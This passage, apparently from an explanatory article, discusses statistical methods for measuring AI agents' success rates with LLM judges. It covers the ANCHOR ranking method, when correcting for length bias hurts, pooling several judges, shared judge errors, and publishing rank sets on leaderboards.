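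An evaluator whose old labels don't cover every type of trajectory can report a range for the success rate instead of guessing. In one example, the covered types make up 80% of an agent's trajectories, and the successes among them make up 44.5% of all its trajectories. The remaining 20% could all be failures or all be successes, so the success rate lies between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Assuming that the judge's error rates on short trajectories also applied to the rest gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below the range.

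The best case for reusing old data comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*. Their method, ANCHOR, estimates where a new chatbot would rank in human preferences before any person has compared it with another. Human votes on older chatbots first give each of those a score. ANCHOR then assumes that the log-odds of a judge preferring reply *i* to reply *j* are

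c × (score of *i* − score of *j*) + bias(features of *i*) − bias(features of *j*)

The number c measures how strongly the judge responds to real differences in score, and the bias function measures how features such as length and formatting shift its verdicts. ANCHOR estimates both from the judge's verdicts on the older chatbots. It then finds the score that best fits the judge's verdicts on the new chatbot.

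Zhou, Zhang and colleagues prove that this identifies the new chatbot's score even if its replies have a different mix of features from the older chatbots' replies. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of replies, they report smaller errors in scores and ranks than competing methods produce. The proof assumes that the older replies cover the kinds of reply the new chatbot gives, and that which chatbot wrote a reply has no effect beyond what the recorded features capture.

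That exclusion is hard to justify for agents. An evaluator listing features in advance would probably have thought of length and the number of tool calls, but not of the turn rule that GPT-6 Sol cited against Claude. Nobody yet knows which features make strong agents' failed coding patches convincing. ANCHOR's evidence also comes from choices between replies, so it has not yet been shown to work on trajectories.

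### When removing a bias removes quality

Another approach is to estimate a judge's bias toward long answers from its own verdicts and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the verdicts alone don't contain enough information to do this. Suppose a judge picks a long answer over a short one three times out of four. The long answer may be better, or the two may be equally good and the judge biased toward length. Any mixture of these explanations predicts the same verdicts. More comparisons don't help, because each answer has the same length in all of them. In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, every split between quality and length bias fitted the data equally well.

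Standard software still produces a corrected ranking because it starts by assuming that quality is unrelated to length. The correction helps when this is roughly true. As Xu and colleagues increased the correlation between quality and verbosity, the correction helped less, and it began to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup. It helped on LLMBar, a test set with bad answers that look appealing, and hurt on two other datasets, SummEval and Nectar. A coding agent might likewise write longer patches because they handle more cases, and correcting for length would then take away credit the agent had earned.

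Xu and colleagues offer two remedies that add information from outside the verdicts. An evaluator can label a few items and use the correction only if it improves agreement with those labels. With at least ten labeled items, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 simulated decisions, although the underlying data were too limited to rule out an error rate of up to 6%. Alternatively, the evaluator can show the judge the same content in a short and a long form, so any difference in the verdicts must come from length. ANCHOR avoids the problem for older chatbots because human votes determine their scores.

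### Pooling several judges

If judges make different mistakes, combining their verdicts should cancel some of the errors. This happened on tau-bench, where GPT-6 Sol's errors favored GPT-4o and the other three judges' errors favored Claude. Li detected no agent-dependent error when a conversation counted as a success only if at least three of the four judges passed it. The judged gap was off by 2.7 points for airline tasks and 0.5 for retail.

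The rule for ties mattered a lot because the judges split two against two on 27% of the conversations. Counting ties as passes exaggerated the retail gap by 8.3 points. Li tried different rules after seeing the results, and a developer without labels would not have known which to choose.

On SWE-bench, all three judges were more lenient with stronger agents, so their biases mostly did not cancel out. The error of a majority vote still depended detectably on the agent in 11 of the 20 version pairs. Its average error was 4.3 points, slightly more than the 3.8 for single judges. Averaging the judges' stated probabilities reduced the error to 3.0 points but did not remove the dependence on the agent.

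Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three leading models judge the work of 32 others. The judges' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual outputs had a correlation of only 0.72, and they agreed least about the best outputs. Song and colleagues argue that much of the agreement comes from the judges reacting to the same surface features.

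Shared mistakes also undermine methods that use several judges to avoid labeling. The pattern of agreement among three judges is enough to calculate an agent's success rate if the judges err independently of one another on trajectories with the same features and outcome. When Ameur and colleagues made shared errors more common in a simulation, this method's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points. The error from a random audit of 10% of the trajectories stayed below one point.

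*Beyond Consensus* (2025), a study led from the National University of Singapore, reports a result more favorable to pooling. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had all 14 grade the feedback. Experts labeled the feedback from six of the models. Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but also more than 75% of the invalid feedback.

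The worst single judge's estimate of one model's share of valid feedback was off by 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of all 14 judges reduced the largest error to 14.8 points, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired missing and badly formatted verdicts. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges rejected reduced it to 2.8. The best method estimated each judge's error rates from five labeled models and applied them to the others, which reduced the largest error to 1.2 points.

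This last method is a form of transported calibration, which did badly on agents. It assumes that error rates are stable, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. One reason it could work here is that only about 7% of the feedback was invalid, so unequal false acceptance rates had little effect on the totals. The success is also less useful for ranking than it looks, because four of the six labeled models had between 92.8% and 93.5% valid feedback, and an error of 1.2 points is enough to put them in any order. The judges were also reading short comments on programs, not agent trajectories.

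### What a leaderboard should publish

Li recommends publishing each agent's audited error rates next to its judged score. These rates need confidence intervals too. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks, an audit of 80 tasks will include about 16 failures. If the judge passes eight of them, the false acceptance rate is 50%, with a 95% interval from roughly 28% to 72%.

A leaderboard should also show which ranks the evidence allows. Ameur and colleagues define an agent's **rank set** by counting. Its best possible rank is one plus the number of agents that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of agents minus the number that are clearly worse. Here is an invented leaderboard, with intervals wide enough that all four hold together with 95% confidence:

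| Agent | Success rate, interval | Clearly better agents | Clearly worse agents | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62–70% | none | C, D | 1–2 |
| B | 55–64% | none | D | 1–3 |
| C | 52–60% | A | D | 2–3 |
| D | 38–47% | A, B, C | none | 4 |

An ordinary leaderboard would list A, B, C and D in that order, although the data are not sufficient to tell whether A beats B or B beats C. Ameur and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the midpoints of the intervals were slightly off. Ranking agents by those midpoints never recovered the true order, while the rank sets contained every agent's true rank each time.

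The calculation has to account for related tasks, such as issues from the same software project. In another simulation, eight equally good agents attempted ten tasks from each of 40 projects. Treating the 400 tasks as independent produced at least one false winner in 18.8% of runs, compared with 3.5% when each project was treated as a unit.

Testing pairs of agents on the same tasks can narrow the rank sets. B's and C's intervals overlap, but if the two agents mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, a paired audit may still show that B is better. B would then rank first or second, and C third.
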